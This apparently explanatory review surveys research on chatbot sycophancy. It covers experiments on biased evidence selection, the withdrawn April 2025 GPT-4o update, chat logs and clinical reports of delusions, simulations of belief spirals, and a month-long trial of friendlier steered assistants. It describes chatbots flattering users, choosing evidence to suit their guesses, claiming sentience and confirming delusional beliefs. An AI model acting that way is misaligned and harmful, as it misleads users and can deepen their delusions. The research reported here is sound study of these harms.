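| Agreeable | A sequence of its own choice, with enthusiastic praise | 11.8% |
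| Confirming | An even sequence that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Unmodified | A sequence of its own choice | 5.9% |

Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the unmodified one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the one that showed random sequences. About 70% of the people in that last group never found the rule, so most of them had good reason to be less confident.

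Only the difference between the random and unmodified chatbots is clear. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming versions, for example, could easily be due to chance. People given random sequences also quit early more often, and 16% of them gave no final rating. But even if a sixth of that group had left without finding the rule, the success rate would still have been about 25%, four times the rate with the unmodified chatbot.

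A more serious limitation is that nobody in the experiment worked without a chatbot. Wason had found that people who choose their own sequences to test mostly pick ones that fit their guess, so unassisted participants might have done just as badly. The results show that an unmodified chatbot was a much worse source of evidence than a random list, but not that it left people worse off than they would have been alone.

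The unmodified chatbot may have chosen its examples for reasons other than pleasing users. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible reasons, including that it treated a user's guess as a request for examples that fit it. Praise doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since the openly flattering version did no worse than the unmodified one. In Rathje's third experiment, too, the selection of facts mattered more than validation.

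### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In the number puzzle, everything a participant learned came from the chatbot's examples. Ordinary advice usually includes some points against what the user has in mind. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how chatbot advice with a mix of points for and against affects people's choices, compared with having no chatbot.

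Their 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30. The tasks included deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger, splitting money between savings and an investment fund, and estimating a tax bill. Most of the tasks involved real money. Conlon and Schwardmann took all 30 from an earlier project by other economists and left out only one of that project's tasks, so they could not pick just the ones likely to produce a particular result.

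After reading about a task, participants said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending the stranger a lot or very little. They then either decided immediately or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The standard chatbot, built on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, had instructions meant to make it resemble consumer products such as ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version was also instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. Each participant experienced all three conditions on different tasks.

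The researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, list the arguments the chatbots raised, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of human assistants. In the average conversation, 62% of the standard chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version.

Without a chatbot, people who leaned towards a higher answer ended up about 1.03 standard deviations above those who leaned towards a lower one. After a conversation with the standard chatbot, the gap was smaller by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The two sides moved towards each other by roughly equal amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. It clearly grew in at most one task, in which participants said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

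With the more sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot (plausible range from 0.10 smaller to 0.04 larger). The extra sycophancy therefore reduced the convergence, and the difference between the two chatbots was too large to be chance. But even the more sycophantic one did not polarize decisions compared with no conversation.

The headline figure of 0.22 is probably a little too high because three of the tasks had only two options. In such a task, someone who would almost certainly have cooperated can change only towards not cooperating, so any conversation that makes people's answers less predictable will bring the two sides closer. When the researchers replaced these choices with people's stated confidence in each option, the overall effect was 0.13.

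Randomness can't explain the rest, because people's errors on tasks with a correct answer were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the standard chatbot than without it.

Someone may hear more arguments for his leaning than against it and still move away from it if only the opposing arguments are new to him. Suppose he is inclined to send the stranger most of the money and has already thought of three reasons to do so. The chatbot repeats those three and adds two reasons against it that he hadn't thought of. Conlon and Schwardmann propose this as one explanation, and add that people may also discount praise they expect a chatbot to give.

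They asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the results. Of these, 84.7% correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic. When asked to assume that it was, 82.3% predicted that it would polarize people's decisions. Only six predicted both that the conversations would bring people's decisions closer together and that sycophancy would work against this. The wording of the questions may have encouraged the experts to give sycophancy too much weight, but they had read descriptions of the tasks and knew that a chatbot also provides information.

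### Do users want more agreement?

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that users keep wanting more agreement, an assumption behind the worry that competition will make assistants ever more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the standard one on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a choice the researchers honored for a few of them. These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance, but all three favor the standard chatbot.

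Participants in the study by Rathje and his co-authors preferred flattery, which seems to contradict this, but the alternative was a chatbot that challenged their beliefs. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested both comparisons with the same model. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: unmodified, gently flattering, strongly flattering, or "objective", which was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Participants discussed three proposals, such as making a four-day working week standard.

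People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the unmodified and flattering versions did not differ significantly. The unmodified version was already quite agreeable: on a standard test, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version and 90% for the strongly flattering one.

Together these results suggest that people dislike being contradicted but don't want more agreement than ordinary assistants offer. That would also fit Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that people preferred an agreeable assistant, because the researchers had removed approving language from their neutral version.

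A developer would then have little commercial reason to either increase or reduce flattery. But leaving it unchanged can make an assistant considerably less accurate. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Naveed and Fain's unmodified version was accurate 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the less popular objective version.

### Are models growing more sycophantic?

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less one-sided than the experiment's standard chatbot, which was therefore fairly typical. All were less one-sided than the more sycophantic version.

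The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the increase is small enough that it could be chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot, which did not polarize anybody's decisions.

This is reassuring about one kind of sycophancy, but the test covered only a model's first reply to a message about an economic decision. A model might offer balanced arguments at first but give way when the user objects. An analysis called SycEval measured how often three models did this, and Iyer reports that they gave way in 58% of cases. Many of those changes were improvements, however. Batista and Griffiths, citing the same analysis, report that models went from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases. SycEval covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether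 the tendency is growing.

Developers can also change an assistant's behaviour in a single update. Anthropic reported that it roughly halved sycophancy in a test on relationship advice, so sycophancy might fall quickly, and it could presumably rise just as quickly. A smooth trend across 54 models is therefore weak evidence about how any particular product will behave next year.

### How far the results conflict

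Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies used different comparisons. Rathje's team and Conlon and Schwardmann both compared an ordinary assistant with a group that got no advice from one, and neither found polarization. On gun control, the unmodified chatbot had no significant effect on extremity. In the 30 decisions, the standard chatbot brought people closer together. *DeliberationBench* also found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed after they discussed policies with unmodified models. Batista and Griffiths used a stricter test, comparing their unmodified chatbot with giving people better evidence. An assistant can fail that test without making anyone more extreme.

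They also measured how sure people were of a guess. Confidence can rise while positions converge, as it did in the 30 decisions. People who had talked to the standard chatbot were more certain that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. Some of that certainty was justified, because their answers had improved. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further but reduced errors by less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. Batista and Griffiths argue that an assistant that selects evidence to suit the user should have this effect.

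The chatbots also differed in how one-sided they were. The confirming chatbot in the number puzzle never showed anything that contradicted a guess, while 38% of the standard chatbot's arguments in the 30 decisions opposed the user's leaning. Among Conlon and Schwardmann's measures, the share of supporting arguments predicted polarization best and flattering language predicted it worst. All three studies therefore suggest that leaving out opposing evidence or arguments matters more than using a warm tone.

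The remaining disagreement is about assistants told to be sycophantic. Rathje and colleagues found that these assistants made attitudes more extreme than a chat about pets did, while Conlon and Schwardmann found no polarization compared with no chat. Imprecise estimates don't explain the disagreement. If people on both sides of an issue move 2.7 points outwards, the gap between them widens by 5.4 points. Assuming a standard deviation of 30 points, that is 0.18 standard deviations, far above 0.04, the top of Conlon and Schwardmann's plausible range.

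The chatbots' instructions may explain some of the difference. Rathje's flattering chatbots were told to validate the user's political view, while Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version was told to build confidence and still raised some opposing arguments (23% of the total). It would help to know what share of the arguments on gun control opposed the user.

The difference between an attitude and a choice may matter too. Rating gun control at 73 instead of 70 has no financial consequence, whereas a bad answer in most of the 30 tasks reduced the earnings of the participant or someone else. But several of the six tasks without money at stake asked for a judgement, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, or between subjective tasks and those with a correct answer. Attitudes in general therefore don't seem to be the exception, though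 attitudes tied to a political party might be. The researchers acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects on subjects tied to people's identity.

A simpler possibility is that people have already heard the main arguments about guns and abortion. Whether an assistant mentions the opposing case would then make little difference to what they know, so talking to it is less likely to pull them back towards the middle. In an unfamiliar task, even a biased adviser will probably mention something they had overlooked. People who had misunderstood a task at first did seem to converge more after talking to the standard chatbot, though this difference could be due to chance. Researchers could test whether familiarity matters by having the same people discuss both familiar and unfamiliar political questions with the same chatbots.

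Polarization also includes how people feel about each side, not just their opinions and choices. The experiment by Kim and colleagues did not change people's positions, but it temporarily reduced how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compares a debate in which an AI keeps trying to win with a discussion in which it looks for common ground, and concludes that the design of the dialogue affects how people's attitudes towards the other side change. An assistant could therefore change how people feel about their opponents without changing their opinions on political issues such as tax.

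The Financial Times' data editor has claimed more broadly that AI steers users towards mainstream and expert opinion, while social media steer them towards the fringes. According to Semafor's *Sycophantic AI might make us meaner, research suggests* (2026), he reasons that AI companies' customers usually want reliable facts, whereas social media reward whatever gets attention. The improved accuracy in the 30 decisions fits his claim. On questions without a correct answer, though, the experiment shows only that the two sides moved closer together, and people can also converge on a poor answer.

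### Months of use

None of these studies settles what happens to someone who talks to an agreeable assistant for months. The number puzzle took about five minutes. Conlon and Schwardmann found no change in the effect between the first five decisions and the last five, but the session lasted about an hour and each decision concerned a new subject. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, which is mildly encouraging. But the researchers did not assign how often people used AI, and people who get useful advice from it may use it more for that reason.

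If someone discusses the same suspicion with an assistant every evening, Batista and Griffiths' argument implies that each example chosen to fit the suspicion would make her surer of it, as long as she took the examples as independent evidence. The researchers think this could help explain reports of delusional beliefs after long conversations, but their evidence comes from a puzzle about even numbers, so it supports that explanation only weakly. This effect might fade if she ran out of convincing examples, learned to discount the assistant's agreement, or mentioned the idea to a friend who thought it absurd.

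Assistants may also become more agreeable as they learn about a user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine leading models with and without information such as the user's personality and earlier conversations. The information made the models' replies more emotionally attuned to the user, but its effect on their independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. The study did not measure people's beliefs. The chatbots in the experiments had at most a few minutes of conversation to learn from, so their effects may be a poor guide to those of an assistant that remembers a year of someone's opinions.

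## The 2025 GPT-4o update and reports of delusional beliefs

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and made it so flattering that the company withdrew the update in less than a week. In the same year, doctors, lawyers and journalists described users who had come to hold delusional beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. The update was live too briefly to explain beliefs that developed over months, but people often connect the two. For example, a New York Times article about such users prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the update.

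### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI trains its models to produce replies that score well on several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

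OpenAI believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores a reply that corrects a user's mistake 1 point higher than a reply that goes along with it, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total score, the correction still scores 0.4 points higher (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). At 40%, the agreeable reply scores 0.2 points higher, and by the formula that Shapira and his co-authors analysed, training will then make agreement more common. OpenAI didn't give the real weights, and it called its account an early assessment.

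OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem with the model, which was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night the company changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

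OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. None of its standard pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly covered harm that malicious users might do. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but a small number of users who tried the new version liked it, and the company trusted them over the testers. That trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had also been trained to earn.

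In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the update's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over a model's behaviour even if users rate the model well.

Neither post measures how the update changed anyone's opinions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and GPT-4o remained popular enough that some users protested when OpenAI later removed it altogether. In the experiments on flattering chatbots, one conversation moved political attitudes by a few points. A few days with the April version therefore probably changed most people's views very little, but averages like these provide almost no information about rare, severe cases.

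### What clinicians, court filings and journalists report

The standard American psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. Psychosis is a broader condition that can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thinking. The press often uses the term "AI psychosis", but Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions" because it refers to a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

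There is little clinical evidence so far. Moore and colleagues cite a case study of one person by Pierre and colleagues and a larger review by Olsen and colleagues. The review searched a large sample of psychiatrists' notes and found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health, a category that includes harms other than delusions. Neither team analysed the patients' conversations with chatbots.

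Two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The complaints give only the plaintiffs' account and were written to support their claims, so they don't establish what caused the alleged harms.

Most of the detail about these cases comes from journalists. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) summarises the New York Times' account of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. He began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025, and within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Ketamine can itself make the world feel unreal, so it is another possible cause of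 his beliefs. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say chatbots have harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases, and press reports linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These counts include only people who contacted the organisation or whose story reached a reporter. Without a denominator, we can't calculate a rate from them.

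In July 2025, the Wall Street Journal published an article headlined *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse*. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of how chatbots behave around delusions, cites the article. A chatbot's admission is weak evidence that it caused harm, because a sycophantic model will also tend to agree with a user who accuses it of doing harm.

Technology has featured in delusions for at least a century. A psychiatric paper of 1919 described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, and radio and television later appeared in delusions too. Someone who was about to become ill anyway might build a delusion around a chatbot just because it was there. But unlike a radio, a chatbot replies to what the person says and can agree with it.

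### How endorsements add up

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has found a flaw in modern encryption. He describes the idea to an assistant, which says it looks sound. He assumes the assistant is twice as likely to say this if he is right as if he is wrong.

His odds of being right start at 1 to 9, and each endorsement doubles them. After five endorsements they are 32 to 9, and his confidence has risen from 10% to 78%. But if the assistant endorses every idea, its approval is equally likely whether he is right or wrong, so his confidence should still be 10%. He has made the same mistake as someone in the number puzzle who takes a chosen example for a random one.

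He also treated the five endorsements as five separate opinions. Even an honest adviser asked the same question five times will mostly repeat the same judgement, so he should have given the later answers much less weight than the first.

Chandra and colleagues modelled this idea as a simulated conversation. The simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In each round, she states an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability she currently gives it. The chatbot then receives two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic chatbot says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. The user then updates her belief using Bayes' theorem.

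In the basic version, she assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 toward the answer it supports. She reaches 99% confidence in the false answer once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it, which the researchers called a catastrophic spiral. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting.

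Such spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they were significantly more common when even 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all replies were sycophantic, half of the users became convinced of the false answer and half of the true one, depending on which opinion they happened to state first. The chatbot did not favor either answer. When it agreed with a user, she became a little surer and more likely to state the same opinion again. A chatbot that made up random evidence, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic one.

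Preventing the chatbot from making things up helped but did not solve the problem. When the user states the false opinion, at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), and a sycophantic chatbot reports that one. An impartial chatbot would report supporting evidence only 40% of the time. This agrees with the experiments on people, where the selection of facts and arguments mattered more than praise.

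### When the user suspects flattery

A user who knows exactly how sycophantic the assistant is has good protection against being misled by its approval. Suppose the man with the encryption idea knows that the assistant automatically approves 60% of the time and otherwise judges honestly, approving two-thirds of good ideas and one-third of bad ones. It will approve a good idea 87% of the time and a bad one 73% of the time, so each approval should multiply his odds that the idea is good by only 1.18. Five approvals raise the probability from 10% to about 20%. A single rejection halves the odds, because the assistant only rejects an idea when it is judging honestly.

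Real users don't know how often a chatbot's replies are sycophantic, so Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who suspects flattery and has to estimate how common it is from the conversation. Delusional spirals were much rarer for this user than for the trusting user, but still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. From 60% upwards they became rarer again, because so much agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect. A sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth misled the suspicious user more than one that could invent evidence, probably because selective facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

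The effect on the suspicious user has to be small, however, because she starts at even odds and reasons correctly about how the chatbot works. Probability theory implies that such a user can reach 99% confidence in something false in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the levels of flattery she considers possible. The researchers acknowledge that some of the increases are small, but quote OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

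That multiplication is valid only if the simulated rates apply to real people, and there is no reason to expect them to. The researchers chose the settings arbitrarily, within a range that seemed plausible. The simulated user is easier to mislead than most people in some ways, because it discusses a single question for 100 rounds and has no source of information besides the chatbot. It is harder to mislead in others, because it never gets tired, wishes that something were true, or becomes attached to the chatbot.

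The researchers' estimate of how sycophantic real models are comes from SycEval, which also counted changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

The simulation shows that being rational is not enough to protect someone who relies on a flattering source, but not that this is what happened to Torres or Brooks. Both men came to suspect that their chatbot was flattering them and continued anyway, which fits both the model and simpler explanations, such as wanting the story to be true.

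### How often it happens

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, this is roughly 560,000 people a week.

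OpenAI identified these cases using detailed written guides to the signs, which it had reviewed with outside clinicians. The company warns that when something is this rare, even an accurate detector will produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical example, 100 people in a million have such an emergency, and the detector finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else, that adds about 600 people, for a total of 690, or 0.07% of the million. Only about one in eight of the people flagged would actually be having an emergency. A detector that misses many cases would instead make the estimate too low. OpenAI doesn't say how large either error is.

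The estimate also includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT. Some users of any popular product will have psychosis or mania. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to the number, researchers would need the rate among similar people who don't use it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of them researchers at Anthropic, examined what the assistant said in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's view of reality, from none to severe. "Severe" meant that the assistant had confirmed delusional beliefs or provided fabricated information.

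By this measure, about 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%) were severe. The similarity to OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the assistant behaved badly. One person could have many such conversations, and most people who receive a fabricated fact are not delusional.

In 0.048% of conversations, or about 700, the researchers also found signs that the user had adopted a false belief, such as thanking Claude for opening their eyes or acting on the belief. People had cancelled subscriptions, sent confrontational messages and ended relationships. Most expressed no regret. The researchers think the 0.048% figure is too low, because they saw each conversation in isolation and many people never report back. But it could be too high, since the classifier can mistake fiction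 or an existing belief for a new one.

The check on the classifier was fairly lenient. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so the classifier could rate a conversation severe when a human rated it moderate and still pass.

In the conversations rated moderate or severe, Claude mainly validated what the user already believed, with words like "CONFIRMED", and seldom invented anything itself. The user then built on the validation. In most groups of similar conversations, the problem grew worse as the conversation continued. Some users believed that relatives and intelligence agencies were spying on them, and others that they were prophets, but the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling.

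This pattern fits the feedback loop in the simulation, but it doesn't show whether the user or the assistant caused the escalation. Someone whose delusion is getting worse even without the assistant's influence will make wilder claims as the conversation continues, and an assistant that agrees with everything will agree with those too. Without a comparison group of similar people whose assistant did not agree, there is no way to tell how much the agreement contributed to the delusion.

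The researchers also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and to those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. OpenAI had added the same kind of rating to GPT-4o's training. The share of problematic conversations in this set rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was new models, different users or a greater willingness to confide in Claude.

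### The chat logs of 19 users

Moore and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 users who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or a relative's. They recruited participants through a survey, the Human Line Project and referrals from journalists. One of the 19 users died by suicide. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Nine users discussed their own pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient.

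A Gemini model labelled every message for 28 features. When the researchers checked 560 of its labels by hand, it agreed with the human majority 78% of the time. By these labels, 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. One chatbot told a user that his idea was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

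More than 70% of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic, but this includes messages that only summarised what the user had said, which a good listener also does. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much these logs differ from those of other heavy users. The researchers also left out logs without evidence of delusions, so they could describe delusional conversations but couldn't determine which conversations lead to delusions.

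After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Affection may keep people talking, or it may be more common among people who already plan to talk for a long time.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from 19 people recruited in the same way to study how users and chatbots influence each other. Its statistical model uses earlier messages from both sides to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion, with the influence of each message fading over time. The model predicted users' messages much better when it included the chatbot's earlier messages as well as the users' own. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker but faded more slowly, and exceeded the users' influence on it after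 about two turns. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on itself, meaning that once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

The chatbot's influence on the user still faded quickly, with half of it gone within a single turn (0.81 turns). This figure is based on what people wrote next, so it doesn't show how long they held a belief.

Mehta and colleagues say that prediction of this kind is necessary for cause and effect but doesn't prove it. If a user and a chatbot are discussing the same theory, each side's messages will predict the other's whether or not either persuades anyone. The labelling could also create some of the connection, because the model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it. A delusional reply from the chatbot might therefore make the user's next message look more delusional than it was. For about a third of the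 user messages that the model labelled as delusional, most of the human judges disagreed.

The researchers regard a controlled experiment as unethical because it would expose people to a chatbot that might make them ill. But companies already do something similar when they test a new model on some of their users. OpenAI could compare how many users with and without the new model later showed signs of psychosis or mania. At a rate of 0.07% a week, about 70 people in a group of 100,000 would show these signs each week, enough to notice if the number rose by half. If users were assigned to the groups at random, a difference would be much better evidence that the model was the cause than any collection of chat logs.

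### Newer models

OpenAI reports that on 677 difficult mental health conversations, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the October 2025 GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. On the company's automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the new model behaved as intended in 92% of cases, compared with 27% for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard for judging replies, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. An improvement is still credible, because the company was training for this behaviour. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in their GPT-5 conversations, but they had too few of these to compare the model with GPT-4o.

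Independent tests in 2026 have mostly used scripted or simulated users. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared conversations in which an increasingly distressed user either did or did not have a delusion. When the user had no delusion, every model responded unsafely in fewer than 6% of conversations. When the user had one, the models split into a safer and a less safe group, and the smaller open models intervened less often. Models recognised the distress about equally well in both kinds of conversation when asked directly, so the failure was in how they responded to it.

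It may help if the assistant tracks the user's state. *AI Psychosis* (2026) measured how delusional language changed as simulated users talked to GPT-5 and two small open models. The language changed much less when the assistant received a running score of how delusional the user's language was.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that many existing tests are too short to detect gradual deterioration, so it tests models in long conversations. These are closer to the reported cases, which developed over weeks. However, the users are simulated and hold no beliefs, so the tests can compare how safely models reply, but not measure how many people safer replies would keep from becoming deluded.

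## Month-long trials of attachment to an assistant

The chat logs of people with delusions could not show whether affection keeps people talking to an assistant. Trials that randomly assign people to a friendlier or more distant assistant for several weeks test this better. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials, run at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute.

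The researchers borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can still crave cigarettes after they stop being enjoyable. The researchers asked whether an assistant that behaves like a friend could cause a mild version of this separation between wanting and liking.

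Before the trial, 33% of the participants said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most had used general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, not apps designed for companionship.

### Adjusting friendliness in measured doses

Kirk and her co-authors changed the model's internal calculations to make it friendlier. Instructing it to be friendly would have been simplest, but an instruction doesn't precisely control how friendly an assistant is, and a user can undo it by asking the assistant to behave differently.

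A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. They first multiply it by a number, λ, that sets the strength:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

In an invented example with three numbers, the activations are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the vector is (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). With λ at 0.5, the new activations are (2.2, −0.9, 0.2). With λ at −1, which subtracts the vector, they are (1.6, −1.2, 1.1). With λ at 0, the activations don't change and the model behaves as usual.

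To find a vector that controlled friendliness, the researchers generated nearly 16,000 training examples, each with a friendly and a distant reply to the same message. The friendly replies, which the researchers call relationship-seeking, included humour, simulated emotion, personal interest in the user, and claims of lived experience. A training program then adjusted the vector, without changing the model itself, until adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely.

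The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In a pilot with 297 people, the model seemed steadily friendlier as λ increased, and its replies stayed about equally coherent. The setting was also hard to undo. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, friendliness changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for models given only an instruction.

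The vector also affected sycophancy. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% with λ at −1.5 to 88.6% with λ at 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in *Nature* that found friendlier models were less accurate and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Participants with a friendly version therefore probably also got more agreement, and the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness and agreement.

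### Twenty conversations

The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race. Each participant talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks between April and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 people to each value of λ. They also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss personal matters, such as health and relationships, and half to debate British policy. Half of each group had an assistant with a memory of earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started the conversations reached the final session, and dropout was similar across versions of the assistant.

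Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a final survey about a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the studies.

The table compares the two friendly versions (λ at 0.5 and 1) with the two distant ones (−0.5 and −1) in the month-long trial. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Friendly minus distant |
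|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.40 |
| How likeable it was | +5.44 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.04 |
| Feeling connected to it and understood by it | +10.34 |
| Relying on it between sessions or for advice | +2.71 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
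| Seeing it as a friend and not a tool | +14.48 |

These effects are relative to the distant versions, which were deliberately colder than the unmodified model. Replacing an ordinary assistant with a friendly one would probably make less difference.

People clearly noticed whether their assistant remembered earlier conversations, but memory had no detectable effect on most measures. One reason may be that the friendly versions seemed personalised even without memory. Among participants whose assistant had no memory, those with a friendly version rated it 13.2 points higher for personalisation.

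### Liking fell while attachment rose

In the first conversation, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the distant ones rose by 0.19 points per session. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people finding the distant versions more engaging over time.

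Developers who train assistants on ratings of single conversations would see the 11-point advantage rather than the 4-point one, and so would overestimate how much regular users value friendliness.

The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions of the assistant, and a little faster with the friendlier ones. Over the same period, participants' sense of being connected to the assistant and understood by it fell by 1.7 points a week. Kirk and colleagues argue that the decline in understanding sets these attachments apart from good friendships, where the excitement also wears off but understanding usually deepens.

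The evidence that attachment grew is weaker than the evidence that friendliness increased it. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when the question was about conversations that had finished for good, not just until Monday. Participants were also about to lose a paid task that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. These circumstances could explain much of the rise, but not the 6-point difference between the friendly and distant versions, because they would apply to every version.

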